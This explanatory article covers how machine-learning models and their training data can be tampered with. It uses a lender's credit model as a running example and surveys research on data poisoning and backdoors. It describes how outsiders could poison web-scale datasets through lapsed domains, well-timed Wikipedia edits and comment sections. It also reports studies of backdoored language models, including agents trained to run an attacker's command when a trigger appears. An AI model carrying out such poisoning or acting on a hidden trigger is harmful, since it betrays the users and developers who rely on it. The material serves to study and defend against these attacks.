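# Robustness of machine learning models and datasets to tampering, and what it means for trust in AI

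## What tampering is, and what it means to be robust to it

In machine learning, a developer builds software by running a program that finds patterns in training data, such as past cases with known outcomes, rather than by writing rules by hand. The resulting model predicts the outcomes of new cases. Lenders use such models to judge loan applications, hospitals to read scans, and email providers to filter spam. In many of these settings, someone stands to gain from a wrong answer. Tampering means deliberately changing a model, its training data or its input to alter what the model does. A model is robust to tampering if such changes make little difference. The US standards agency NIST counts robustness among the elements of trustworthy AI, but calling a model robust means very little without specifying which changes it withstands and how much they affect it.

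Suppose a lender has records of 10,000 past loans and wants a model to approve or refuse new applicants. Other people have several chances to interfere between the first record and the model's first decision.

### From past loans to a decision

Each record holds what the lender knew about a borrower at the time: income, existing debts, the amount requested, and the purpose of the loan. It also holds a label, "repaid" or "defaulted", which the model learns to predict. Someone with access to the records could change the facts, for instance by raising the incomes of borrowers who defaulted, or change only the labels. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, states that inverted labels may lead a credit-scoring model to systematically approve high-risk loans or turn away legitimate borrowers. Researchers call this kind of tampering "poisoning".

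Training turns the records into numbers called weights, which help determine a model's output, according to the *Glossary* of NTIA, the US telecommunications agency. Logistic regression, a standard method in credit scoring, has roughly one weight for each piece of information. The program multiplies income by one weight and debts by another, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability of repayment. The weights are arbitrary at first, so the predictions are poor. The training program compares the predictions with the labels, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors, and repeats this many times. A neural network works on the same principle but has far more weights, from thousands to many billions, arranged in layers. These models would still run if the lender deleted all 10,000 records after training. For the same reason, correcting a false record after training doesn't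 change the model, and the lender has to train it again.

Many developers download a model that another organisation has already pretrained, which means it has had a large first round of training on general data. They then fine-tune it with a smaller round of training on their own data. This practice is most familiar from chatbots, but it is also used with tables of loan data. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) concludes that the newest pretrained models for tabular data are serious candidates for predicting credit risk, particularly where a lender has few defaults to learn from. Some of these models need no fine-tuning. The lender supplies its past loans together with the new application, and the model predicts without any change to its weights. If one of those loan records has been altered, the change takes effect at the next prediction, with no training in between.

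Downloading a pretrained model saves effort but increases the number of people who could tamper with the lender's model. The lender did not see the pretraining data, choose the weights, or write most of the training software. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's classification of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), lists control of source code as a possible attacker capability and gives as examples the random number generator and third-party libraries that a training program relies on.

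After training, the model's weights are stored in a file. Anyone who can write to that file can change some of the weights or replace them all. A digital signature lets the lender check its copy against the original, which protects against this danger but not the earlier ones. Once the model is in use, the applicant supplies its input by filling in a form, so tampering at this stage doesn't require a break-in.

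### The four parts of a robustness claim

Researchers have used "robust" to describe models that withstand attackers, models that keep working in a new hospital, and explanations that do not change when the model is retrained. Philosophers of science have proposed a four-part definition that covers all of these uses. The target is the thing that should stay stable, and the modifier is the thing that someone or something changes. The domain is the range of changes under consideration, and the tolerance is how far the target may move. A target is robust to a modifier if no change within the domain moves the target by more than the tolerance.

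Let T be the target before any change, T<sub>m</sub> the target after a change m, D the domain and α the tolerance. If d is a measure of distance, the target is robust if d(T, T<sub>m</sub>) ≤ α for every m in D. A single exception, however unlikely, makes the claim false. The changes need not happen, because the claim is about what the target would do if they did.

For the lender, the four parts might look like this, with invented but plausible numbers.

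| | Altered records | Altered application |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The model's accuracy on loans outside the 10,000 | The decision on one applicant |
| Modifier | The "repaid" and "defaulted" labels | The income stated on the form |
| Domain | Any flips of up to 100 labels | Any increase of up to 5% |
| Tolerance | A fall of one percentage point | None: a refusal must stay a refusal |

Both columns describe a "robust loan model", but neither claim implies the other. Even if the lender could establish the claim about records, an insider could still secure a friend's loan by flipping a few dozen labels on borrowers who resemble that friend. The claim would remain true because average accuracy would hardly change, but it doesn't cover tampering aimed at one person's loan decision.

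Domain and tolerance matter just as much. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports how flipped labels affect models that recognise handwritten digits. Logistic regression lost 2.4 percentage points of accuracy with 5% of the labels flipped and about 7 points with 20%. A random forest, which takes a vote among many small decision trees, never lost more than 0.75 points. With a tolerance of three points, logistic regression's loss is acceptable at 5% but not at 20%. With a tolerance of ten points, both models' losses are acceptable at both levels. Such results can disprove a claim of robustness but cannot prove it, because the definition covers every possible set of flips and an experiment tries only some of them. The numbers also do not carry over to the lender, because they come from digit recognition rather than loan decisions.

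### Threat models

Tampering is a change that a person chooses, so the domain has to describe what that person can do. Security researchers call this description a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) divides it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. An applicant to the lender wants an approval, can change a few entries on a form, and probably knows little about the model. A dishonest employee might know everything about the model and want it to refuse one competitor's customers.

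Outsiders most easily overlook how much the attacker knows. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the training data and the model in full, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows almost nothing but may be able to send queries and see the answers, for example through an online form that gives an instant provisional decision. Gray-box attacks lie in between. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming full knowledge, because a model that withstands a fully informed attacker also withstands one who knows less, but the reverse does not hold. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) likewise assumes that an attacker who tampers with training records knows the data, the model's design and its weights at every step of training. The paper separates the ability to change records within fixed bounds,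 as a lender's clerk might by rounding incomes up, from the ability to replace some records with almost anything, as a data supplier might by inventing borrowers.

Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. If the lender's claim of being "robust to manipulated applications" covers any manipulation at all, a refused applicant can disprove it by copying out the form of someone the lender approved. But if the lender leaves the range of manipulations vague, it can answer every failure by saying it never meant that sort. Once the range is stated, an attack that exceeds it does not refute the claim, though it may well show that the claim was of little use in practice.

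The same goes for numbers. Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, trained models on about 396,000 loans from the US platform Lending Club and then altered the applications. They confined the changes to entries that an applicant could plausibly influence: income, debt relative to income, the balance on credit cards and similar accounts, the share of available credit in use, the purpose of the loan, and the zip code. Two of their methods shift the numerical entries by up to a tenth of their range, in whatever direction makes the borrower look safer. Another seeks the smallest change that reverses the decision, with no limit fixed in advance. All three use the model's own weights and push borrowers who in fact defaulted towards approval. A fourth needs no knowledge of the model and corrupts a tenth of the values, setting numbers to their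 highest or lowest and swapping categories. The results for one model, a type of neural network called a transformer, were these:

| Applications | Accuracy | Defaults caught | Loans predicted to default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 82.4% | 75.9% | 17,383 |
| Shifted by up to a tenth of the range | 80.4% | 65.6% | 16,113 |
| Corrupted without regard to the model | 79.5% | 73.9% | 18,737 |
| Smallest change that reverses the decision | 77.4% | 50.5% | 14,257 |

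Each row measures a different aspect of the model's robustness, and the choice of column matters as much as the choice of row. In the last row, accuracy falls by 5 points and the share of defaults caught falls by about 25. A lender that tolerates a drop of six points would call the model robust on accuracy but very fragile on defaults caught. The size of the permitted change matters too. In a preliminary test in which the attack could alter every feature, one of the two shifting methods reduced accuracy to 81% when it could move each feature by 2% of its range, and to 60% when it could move each by 40%.

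According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, an attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result) has meaning only under a defined threat model, and rates from different threat models can't be compared directly. A lender therefore learns nothing about its own applicants from a brochure's claim that a model is "92% robust".

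A precise threat model can still describe real people poorly. If the highest income in the data were $250,000, a tenth of the income range would be about $25,000, and a lender that asks for payslips would notice a change that large. Niewzwaag and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are stylised and leave out much of what limits real fraud, including the lender's own checks. Their figures are good evidence that how robust a model appears depends on the question asked, but weaker evidence of how much money a real lender would lose.

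### Tampering and accident

Many things can make a model's predictions wrong without anyone intending it. A recession changes who repays, so patterns from older loans become misleading. Clerks mistype incomes. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* found that TabPFN-3, one of the newest pretrained models, underestimated the average default rate on all 14 of the paper's datasets. That error would help a dishonest borrower, but nobody introduced it deliberately. Vassilev and colleagues exclude such unintended failures, including plain inaccuracy, from their classification of attacks. The boundary between tampering and ordinary behavior is not always clear. A borrower who pays off a credit card the week before applying may do so only to raise their score, even though the information they give is true.

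The distinction matters because an attacker can search for weak points, whereas accidents hit them only by chance. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, but an attacker who can work out where it lies can trigger it directly. The loan figures above show a milder version of this. Careless corruption increased the number of predicted defaults and produced mistakes in both directions, some against good borrowers. The directed changes lowered the number of predicted defaults, and every additional mistake favoured a borrower who would not repay. A lender that has tested its model only against typing errors therefore knows rather little about how it would handle fraud. But if a capable attacker cannot cause a failure within some range of changes, random errors within that range are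 unlikely to cause one either.

### Accuracy, stability and integrity

Accuracy is the share of cases a model gets right, and on ordinary, untampered inputs researchers call it clean accuracy. It is an average over the applicants who happen to turn up. One common measure of robustness puts a worst case inside that average. Carlini and colleagues write it as

E [ max L(f(x′), y) ],

where x is an applicant's true information, y the true outcome, f the model and L a penalty for a wrong prediction. The maximum runs over all altered versions x′ that lie within the permitted distance of x, and E is the average over applicants. Accuracy is easy to estimate from a few hundred cases. The maximum is usually too costly to compute exactly, so evaluators have to approximate it.

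Robustness is worth having only in a model that already does its job, and a model can have one without the other. For example, no altered application can change the decisions of a rule that approves everybody, so the rule is perfectly robust to them, with a tolerance of zero. About 80% of the Lending Club borrowers repaid, so the rule would also be right about 80% of the time, roughly the transformer's accuracy on altered applications, but it would catch no defaults.

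Stability is how little a model's output changes when an input or a training record changes for any reason. It is a matter of degree, while robustness is the claim that the change in output stays within a stated limit. Suppose the lender approves applicants whose estimated chance of repayment is at least 70%. If a slightly inflated income raises one applicant's estimate from 69.5% to 70.5%, the decision changes from rejection to approval even though the estimate is very stable.

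A file, such as a dataset or a set of weights, has integrity if it is exactly the one its maker released. (Vassilev and colleagues use "integrity violation" more broadly, for any attack that forces a model into wrong predictions.) A model whose weights have integrity can still be very fragile. Nobody had changed the weights of the transformer in the table above, but altered applications still cut the share of defaults it caught from about three quarters to a half.

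A model can be accurate and still have been tampered with. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train its loan model. The bank tests the model on loans it has held back and finds it as accurate as the company promised. But the company has planted a backdoor, hidden behaviour that only a particular signal sets off, and it charges customers to learn how to get a loan approved by changing the last few digits of the amount they request. In one of the paper's constructions, under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the company's secret key can feasibly find even a single application on which the tampered model and an honestly trained one disagree. The bank's accuracy test was sound, and a check of the file's integrity would also pass, because the bank holds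 exactly the file that the company released.

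## How altered training data changes a model

An attacker who poisons a dataset doesn't have to edit the model's weights directly. They change some of the records, and the lender's own training program then produces a model that serves their purpose. Researchers therefore treat poisoning as a two-level problem, in which the attacker chooses the records and training on them determines the weights.

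Let C be the records the attacker leaves alone and P the records they add or alter, at most k of them. The attacker's problem is to

maximise G(ŵ) over all P with |P| ≤ k, where ŵ = argmin<sub>w</sub> [ Σ<sub>C</sub> L(f<sub>w</sub>(x), y) + Σ<sub>P</sub> L(f<sub>w</sub>(x), y) ].

The second half is ordinary training, which finds the weights ŵ that give the smallest total penalty L on all the records, both genuine and poisoned. G measures how well the resulting model suits the attacker. For a dishonest employee, G might be the model's estimate of how likely a friend is to repay. For a saboteur, it might be the number of wrong decisions the model makes.

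Nobody can find the most damaging P exactly, except for small models. To score a single choice of P, the attacker has to train a model on it, and there are more than 10<sup>241</sup> ways to pick 100 labels to flip out of 10,000. Real attacks use approximations, so they may do much less damage than the worst possible choice of k records.

Each training record can be thought of as pulling on the model's weights, and when training ends, the pulls cancel out. A poisoned record adds a new pull, so the weights shift until the pulls balance again. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) gives the size of this shift as roughly −εH<sup>−1</sup>g when the loss is smooth and the poisoned share of the data, ε, is small. Here g is the pull of the poisoned records, and H is the curvature of the clean loss, or how firmly the clean records hold the weights in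 place. A few false records barely move the weight for income, because all 10,000 loans help determine it, but they can greatly change a weight that only a few loans help determine.

### Four kinds of poisoning

The usual names for kinds of poisoning overlap, because some describe a method and others a goal.

One way to alter training data is to flip labels, as the insider does when relabeling a few dozen defaulters to help a friend. Every income and debt in the file is still correct, so auditing those entries would not reveal the change, but comparing the labels with the payment history would.

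A saboteur may want to degrade the model generally, making it wrong more often without caring which applicants are affected. This takes a lot of altered records, since the damage has to show up in an average over all applicants. Even the smaller share of labels altered in the digit-recognition experiment, 5%, would mean 500 loans in the lender's file. The damage is also fairly easy to notice if the lender tests the model on loans the saboteur couldn't alter.

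Other attacks use records that are correctly labelled but misleading. Suppose a group of people take out 50 small loans for dental work and repay every one. The records are accurate, but they train the model to treat people who borrow for dental work as safe, and the group can then apply for much larger loans with the same stated purpose. A broker could get a similar effect by passing on only the good customers from one town. Checking each record against the facts does not prevent these attacks, because the records are all true and the deception comes from which ones are in the dataset.

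A backdoor also needs a trigger. Suppose a data supplier invents 20 borrowers with poor finances, gives "musical instruments" as the purpose of each loan, and labels every loan "repaid". That purpose is the trigger, and anyone can enter it on a form.

This leaves clean accuracy intact because logistic regression has a separate weight for each loan purpose, which is multiplied by zero for applications that state a different purpose. If no genuine borrower ever bought musical instruments, training sets that weight from the 20 invented borrowers alone. Their records combine weak finances with repayment, so the easiest way to fit them is to make the weight large. An applicant whose other entries add up to a score of −1 has an estimated 27% chance of repaying. If the weight reaches 4, naming musical instruments raises the same applicant's score to 3 and the estimate to 95%. The other weights hardly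 change, because once the trigger's weight has grown, the model already predicts the 20 false records well and they have little further effect on training.

A test on held-out loans therefore misses the problem unless some of those loans contain the trigger. Neural networks usually have enough spare capacity to learn a rare exception without disturbing their other predictions, though they have no single weight set aside for the trigger.

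An analyst who sorted the lender's table by purpose might well notice 20 weak borrowers who all repaid. Tampering is harder to notice in pretraining datasets, which can contain billions of documents or images, because no one looks at more than a tiny fraction of them.

### How outsiders get data into training sets

Hundreds of papers on poisoning assume that the attacker can already change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined whether an outsider could do this and described two ways to do it.

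Some image datasets contain links to images instead of the images themselves. LAION-400M, for example, lists the web addresses of about 400 million images, each with a caption. Copyright, privacy and storage costs discourage maintainers from distributing the images, so each user downloads them from the original websites, perhaps years later. By then some of the domain names have lapsed, and anyone can buy them and put a different picture at the old address, which the dataset still pairs with the original caption.

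The researchers estimated that an attacker spending $60 a year could control at least 0.01% of the images in any of the ten datasets they examined. Older datasets were easier targets. Expired domains hosted about 6.5% of the images in one from 2010, compared with 0.3% in one from 2022. But even on the day the COYO-700M dataset was released, an attacker could have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000 in total, because compiling the dataset had taken nearly a year and some domains had expired in that time.

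To find out whether people still downloaded these lists, the team bought six lapsed domains per dataset and logged the requests. They served no images, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have tampered with. They also trained a model on a private copy of LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total. The model gave a chosen picture the wrong label they wanted in 60% of attempts. Attacks intended to make a safety filter flag a harmless picture as indecent worked more than 90% of the time.

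The other way to tamper with training data is through Wikipedia, which forbids automated copying of its live pages and instead publishes snapshots at regular intervals. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but an edit made just before a snapshot stays in that snapshot permanently. The researchers could predict when a given article would be copied to within about half an hour. They estimated the chance that a well-timed edit would enter the snapshot before a volunteer removed it. The average was 6.5% for the English Wikipedia. In other languages, the median was 8.2% and the highest figure was 25.3%. These figures leave out account bans and limits on the rate of editing, so an attacker could alter far less than 6.5% of the whole encyclopedia, but that could still be enough for an attack that needs only a few hundred documents.

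Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had bought domains to poison a dataset and found none. In one dataset, a single domain fitted the pattern, but it belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements. Their evidence is about the opportunity for poisoning, and as of the paper's latest version they knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset.

Six of the ten datasets now guard against tampering by publishing a cryptographic hash for each image, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does. The most popular download tool can check the hashes and discard images that don't match. Three datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper have no hashes, possibly because strict checks can discard many usable images. Of 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Most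 of the other 1.8 million had probably changed for harmless reasons, such as a website resizing its pictures, but a strict check would discard them all.

Hashes don't protect against text that was already poisoned when the dataset's maker collected it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied the comment sections of ordinary web pages, where strangers can post text on sites they don't own. They followed simulated comments through the steps that turn web pages into training data. Comments appeared on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use. About 72% of the simulated comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the pages carrying them then passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.13% chance that a comment aimed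 at a random page ends up in the training data.

That is twice Wikipedia's share of the dataset whose filters the researchers used, according to the paper. But it overstates what an attacker could achieve, because it assumes a comment on every page that accepts them. The effort required to place a fixed number of documents is a more useful measure. To get 250 pages through the filters, an attacker would have to try about 187,000, of which some 6,300 would have a comment section, and spammers do work at that scale. The researchers posted only to websites they had set up themselves, so the estimate doesn't account for moderators and spam filters on real sites. The same analysis for online advertisements found that they almost never reach training data, because the archive stores pages before the advertisements load.

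### A fixed number of documents

Researchers used to state how much data an attacker could poison as a percentage of the training data. Zhang and colleagues (2024) poisoned 0.1% of a language model's pretraining data. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, this would mean 260 million poisoned tokens, or about 155,000 documents. If attackers needed to poison a fixed percentage, large models would be safer than small ones because they train on more text.

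*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays nearly constant as models and their datasets grow. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, pretrained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that uses computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions into each of these eight set-ups and repeated every combination three times, training 72 models in all.

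Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. The aim was to train a model to write normally until the trigger appears and then produce gibberish. This backdoor is fairly harmless, but researchers can measure it during pretraining, which they can't do with a backdoor that makes a chatbot answer dangerous questions.

The measure was perplexity. If a model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>n</sub>, the text's perplexity is

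exp( −(1/n) Σ log p<sub>i</sub> ).

The researchers had every model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. Tokens drawn at random from 50 equally likely ones have a perplexity of 50.

With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 or 500 it worked at every size, and by the end of training the increase was above 200. A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens, which were a very different share of each dataset:

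| Parameters | Training tokens | Share from 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

If the share of poisoned documents in the training data were what mattered, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 of them to match the smallest. The backdoor also appeared at about the same point in training for all model sizes, after each model had been trained on a similar number of poisoned documents.

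Part of the explanation may be that, as in the loan example, none of the clean text contains the trigger, so adding more of it doesn't contradict what the model learns from the poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues also mention that larger models may need fewer examples to learn, which would offset any dilution. The experiments don't separate these two effects.

Gibberish might be a special case, so the team also tried a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point and varied the poisoned share of the data between 0.1% and 5%. The number of poisoned examples the model had trained on again determined the success rate, except that the model needed more of them when many were in the same batch (the group of examples processed before each adjustment of the weights). The researchers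 suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn a backdoor. The team ran eight standard tests of language and reasoning on one of the poisoned models, and no score changed by more than one percentage point.

Fine-tuning produced similar results. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples were needed. The team repeated the experiment on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service for customers. For the switch to German, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The number needed depended heavily on the setting that controls how much each example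 changes the model. In one series, the number fell from 90 to 20 as the researchers increased that setting.

For a lender that fine-tunes a chatbot on customer conversations, the lesson is that collecting more conversations wouldn't dilute a few dozen bad ones.

Backdoors don't necessarily last, however. When the researchers continued training the poisoned Pythia models on only clean text, the backdoor's success rate slowly declined. The speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data, but they couldn't explain the pattern. In fine-tuning, the success rate dropped almost to zero when a long run of clean examples followed all the poisoned ones. The researchers also trained the models directly against the unwanted behaviour, using German questions with English answers. This brought the success rate close to zero in Pythia, and 100 such examples were enough to reduce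 it to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. These results are encouraging, but the researchers chose the examples knowing what the backdoor did. A developer who doesn't suspect a backdoor would know less about which examples to use.

Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish whether backdoors from pretraining survive the full, realistic series of later training steps that turns a raw model into a product, and they call earlier evidence on this inconclusive. They tested a narrow set of behaviours, and more complicated ones might need more documents. They also left open which defences would work. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems, so it is a natural extrapolation, but not a tested result, that the number of documents needed stays constant at that scale.

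The paper argues that publishing this work favours defenders. The attacker has to commit to the poisoned documents first, while the defender can inspect both the dataset and the model afterwards, knowing what to look for. Defenders who thought the attack impractical wouldn't look at all. The paper adds that similar attacks were already in the literature, that it does not demonstrate a complete attack, and that its code and data are being withheld. The argument is reasonable for a developer that holds its own training data, but weaker for a lender that downloads somebody else's pretrained model, because the lender has no dataset to inspect.

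### What survives later training

Two studies from 2026 took up the question that Souly and colleagues left open, and at first sight they disagree.

After estimating how many comments would get through, Graf and colleagues tested how such comments affect a model. They pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that included short questions and answers favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. These questions and answers contained no trigger. They then measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to the answer favouring the chosen company than to the same answer with the names swapped. An unpoisoned model with 1.3 billion parameters did so 52.5% of the time. Poisoning 0.1% of the training tokens raised this to 71.5%, and poisoning even 0.001% raised it to 63.7%.

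The models then went through instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on clean examples of helpful and safe replies. Most of the effect disappeared, and larger models lost more of it. At the 0.1% rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%. The 1.3-billion-parameter model still had a shift of 2.6 points, which is hard to tell from noise with only 20 test questions for each pair of companies.

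Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, got nearly the opposite result. They studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks by issuing commands on a computer, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the pretraining data and taught the model to run an attacker's program whenever a trigger appeared. All the later training was clean. It consisted of fine-tuning on examples, then on people's preferences between answers, and finally reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks.

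The backdoor survived all of it and was strongest in the largest model. One trigger was an ordinary file path containing the word "anthropic", the name of the AI company where several of the authors work. With the more effective of two styles of poisoned document, this trigger worked on 13.1% of test requests in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. Another trigger, a string of rare characters, worked on only 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. The poisoned models did as well as unpoisoned ones on clean tasks, and they never issued the attacker's command on a standard set of requests without the trigger.

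These percentages are higher than the success rate on a single try, because the researchers gave the model 32 tries at each request and counted a success if any of them produced the command. They reasoned that a deployed agent would encounter the trigger many times. If the chance of success on a single try is p, the chance of at least one success in 32 tries is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>32</sup>. By that formula, 92.7% corresponds to a success rate per try of only about 8%, and 10.5% corresponds to about 0.35%. The true averages could be higher, because some requests are more susceptible than others. Even a rate of 8% is alarming for an agent that handles thousands of requests a day.

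Side by side, the three studies look like this:

| | Planted behaviour | Poison held constant across sizes | Measured after | Effect of a larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | Number of documents | Pretraining | About the same |
| Graf and colleagues | Preference for a company | Share of tokens | Instruction tuning | Weaker |
| Hu and colleagues | Running a command after a trigger | Both, as every model saw the same amount of text | Agent training | Stronger |

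The real disagreement is between the last two rows, over whether clean training removes more or less of the poison as models grow. The larger models in the comment study kept less of the effect, and lower exposure can't explain this, because they trained on more text at the same poisoned share and so saw more poison.

The trigger is the most likely explanation. Instruction tuning consists of ordinary questions and answers, and a preference for Boeing can show up in ordinary answers, so the tuning can correct it. A backdoor stays dormant throughout clean training, so there is little opportunity to correct it. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), whom Souly and colleagues cite, also found that backdoors persist better in larger models, though they had planted theirs by fine-tuning. The trigger explanation is a guess until somebody tests both kinds of behaviour on the same models, because the two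 2026 studies overlap little in model size or methods of later training.

The results also appear to conflict on how many documents an attack needs. In the earlier experiment 250 were enough, but Hu and colleagues used 0.1% of the data, which by the paper's figures is around half a million short documents. When they cut the number to 2,500, the rare-character trigger succeeded on 1.4% of requests in the largest model, compared with 20% with the full amount. Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 longer documents in the earlier experiment.

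The two results are compatible because the tasks differ greatly in difficulty. In one, the model only has to produce nonsense, and the researchers test it immediately after pretraining. In the other, it has to reproduce an exact command after three more stages of training. Hu and colleagues also didn't vary the size of the dataset, so their results can't show whether the required number stays constant as data grows. They ran each smaller amount of poison only once, and the results were noisy. A tenth of the full amount gave 0.8%, less than the 1.4% from a two-hundredth.

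The figure of 250 documents is therefore not a universal threshold. Graf and colleagues use it to estimate how many web pages an attacker would have to visit, but their comments averaged under 40 words, a small fraction of the length of those documents. In their experiments, the lowest poisoning rate for the largest model was 0.001% of about 52 billion tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments. Even then, instruction tuning removed most of the effect.

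Both 2026 teams released their code. The 2025 team had withheld theirs, which was one reason they thought publication was safe. The case for publishing therefore depends more on the argument that defenders benefit from knowing.

### How overall quality declines

General degradation follows different rules from a backdoor, and here the share of poisoned data does matter. Halder and colleagues trained pairs of language models that were identical except that one of each pair saw corrupted text. They measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text,

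Δ = (perplexity of poisoned model ÷ perplexity of clean model) − 1,

and found that it grows approximately as Cε<sup>a</sup>, where ε is again the poisoned share. The exponent a was not a whole number, and it drifted with the size of the model and the length of training.

The exponent a determines how much a developer gains by cleaning its data. Removing 99% of the poison cuts the damage to a ten-thousandth of its original level if a is 2, but only to a tenth if a is ½.

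If the loss is a smooth function of the weights, poisoning should raise it in proportion to ε raised to an exponent of 2. The poison shifts the weights by an amount proportional to ε, as in the formula near the start of this section. The clean model is at a minimum of the loss, where the slope is zero, so a small shift in any direction raises the loss in proportion to the square of the shift. An exponent that isn't a whole number means that some assumption in this argument fails.

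Halder and colleagues suggest that the cause is rare, extreme examples, which carry much information. Suppose a lender caps the influence of any one loan at a level τ. A higher cap loses less of the information in unusual loans, so that error shrinks as τ<sup>−β</sup>, but it lets false records do more harm, in proportion to ετ<sup>γ</sup>. (β and γ are positive numbers that depend on the data.) The best compromise makes the two errors about equal, at τ ≈ ε<sup>−1/(β+γ)</sup>. The error is then about ε<sup>β/(β+γ)</sup>. Damage is proportional to the square of the error, so its exponent is 2β/(β+γ), which is always below 2.

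In a simplified model that they could solve completely, the answer also depends on how much data there is for each feature. For one typical setting, the exponent is 1 when data are ample and ½ when they are scarce. Ample data means that there are many true records to counter each false one. When data are scarce, most features have no false records, but a feature that does have one has only a few true records, and the false one can outweigh them, as the invented borrowers did with musical instruments.

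The simplified model is a form of linear regression, and the authors acknowledge that applying its results to language models rests on unproven assumptions. Their measurements also used higher poisoning rates than the backdoor studies. So the theory neither supports nor contradicts the finding about 250 documents. A backdoor can work perfectly when only 0.00016% of the training data is poisoned. At that rate, any loss of general quality would be far too small to see, so a developer can't use clean perplexity as a warning sign.

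### Medical misinformation

Misleading medical answers can do harm without a trigger, because patients and doctors will ask about the poisoned topic anyway. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) mixed articles containing false medical advice into The Pile, a public collection of text, and trained language models with 1.3 billion and 4 billion parameters on the result.

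The researchers first sorted the collection's 22 sources by whether outsiders could slip misinformation into them if someone compiled the collection again today. Seven were vulnerable, including Common Crawl and the programming site GitHub. Most of the medical content came from PubMed, the US government's library of biomedical research, but a substantial part came from Common Crawl. The researchers classed Wikipedia as stable because of its volunteers, but noted that a well-timed edit could still get through.

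A commercial chatbot generated 50,000 false articles, averaging 600 tokens each, for less than $100. Poisoned text made up 0.5% or 1% of the training data in the heaviest attacks and 0.001% in the lightest. For the larger model, which had 105 billion tokens of training data, 0.001% would be around 1,700 articles, costing a few dollars to generate.

The researchers then had the models complete simple phrases, such as the name of a treatment followed by "risks", and reviewed hundreds of the resulting passages by hand. Harmful completions increased by 4.8% even when only 0.001% of the training data had been altered, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review. Scores on standard benchmarks, which included questions from medical licensing exams, did not change, so a hospital that chose a model by its exam results would have had no warning. Having medical experts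 screen all the training data instead would be prohibitively expensive, according to another review, *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*.

The experiment assumed that the articles would reach the training data and inserted them directly. It also tested the models without the later tuning that a medical chatbot would normally receive. The results on company preferences suggest that such tuning could remove much of the effect, but it may not correct a false claim about drug doses, because the ordinary helpful conversations used for tuning may never cover that subject.

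Alber and colleagues proposed a safeguard that works even if the poisoned training data is never found. A program extracts the medical claims from a model's answer and looks them up in a database of about 416,000 accepted relationships between medical concepts, such as which drug treats which disease. It flags the answer if any claim has no match. This caught about 92% of harmful passages, and roughly one in five of its warnings was a false alarm.

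## Testing how easily a decision can be changed

A lender can test how fragile its decisions are by making changes itself and seeing which decisions come out differently. The result depends heavily on the kind of change it tries, even in a case small enough to work out by hand.

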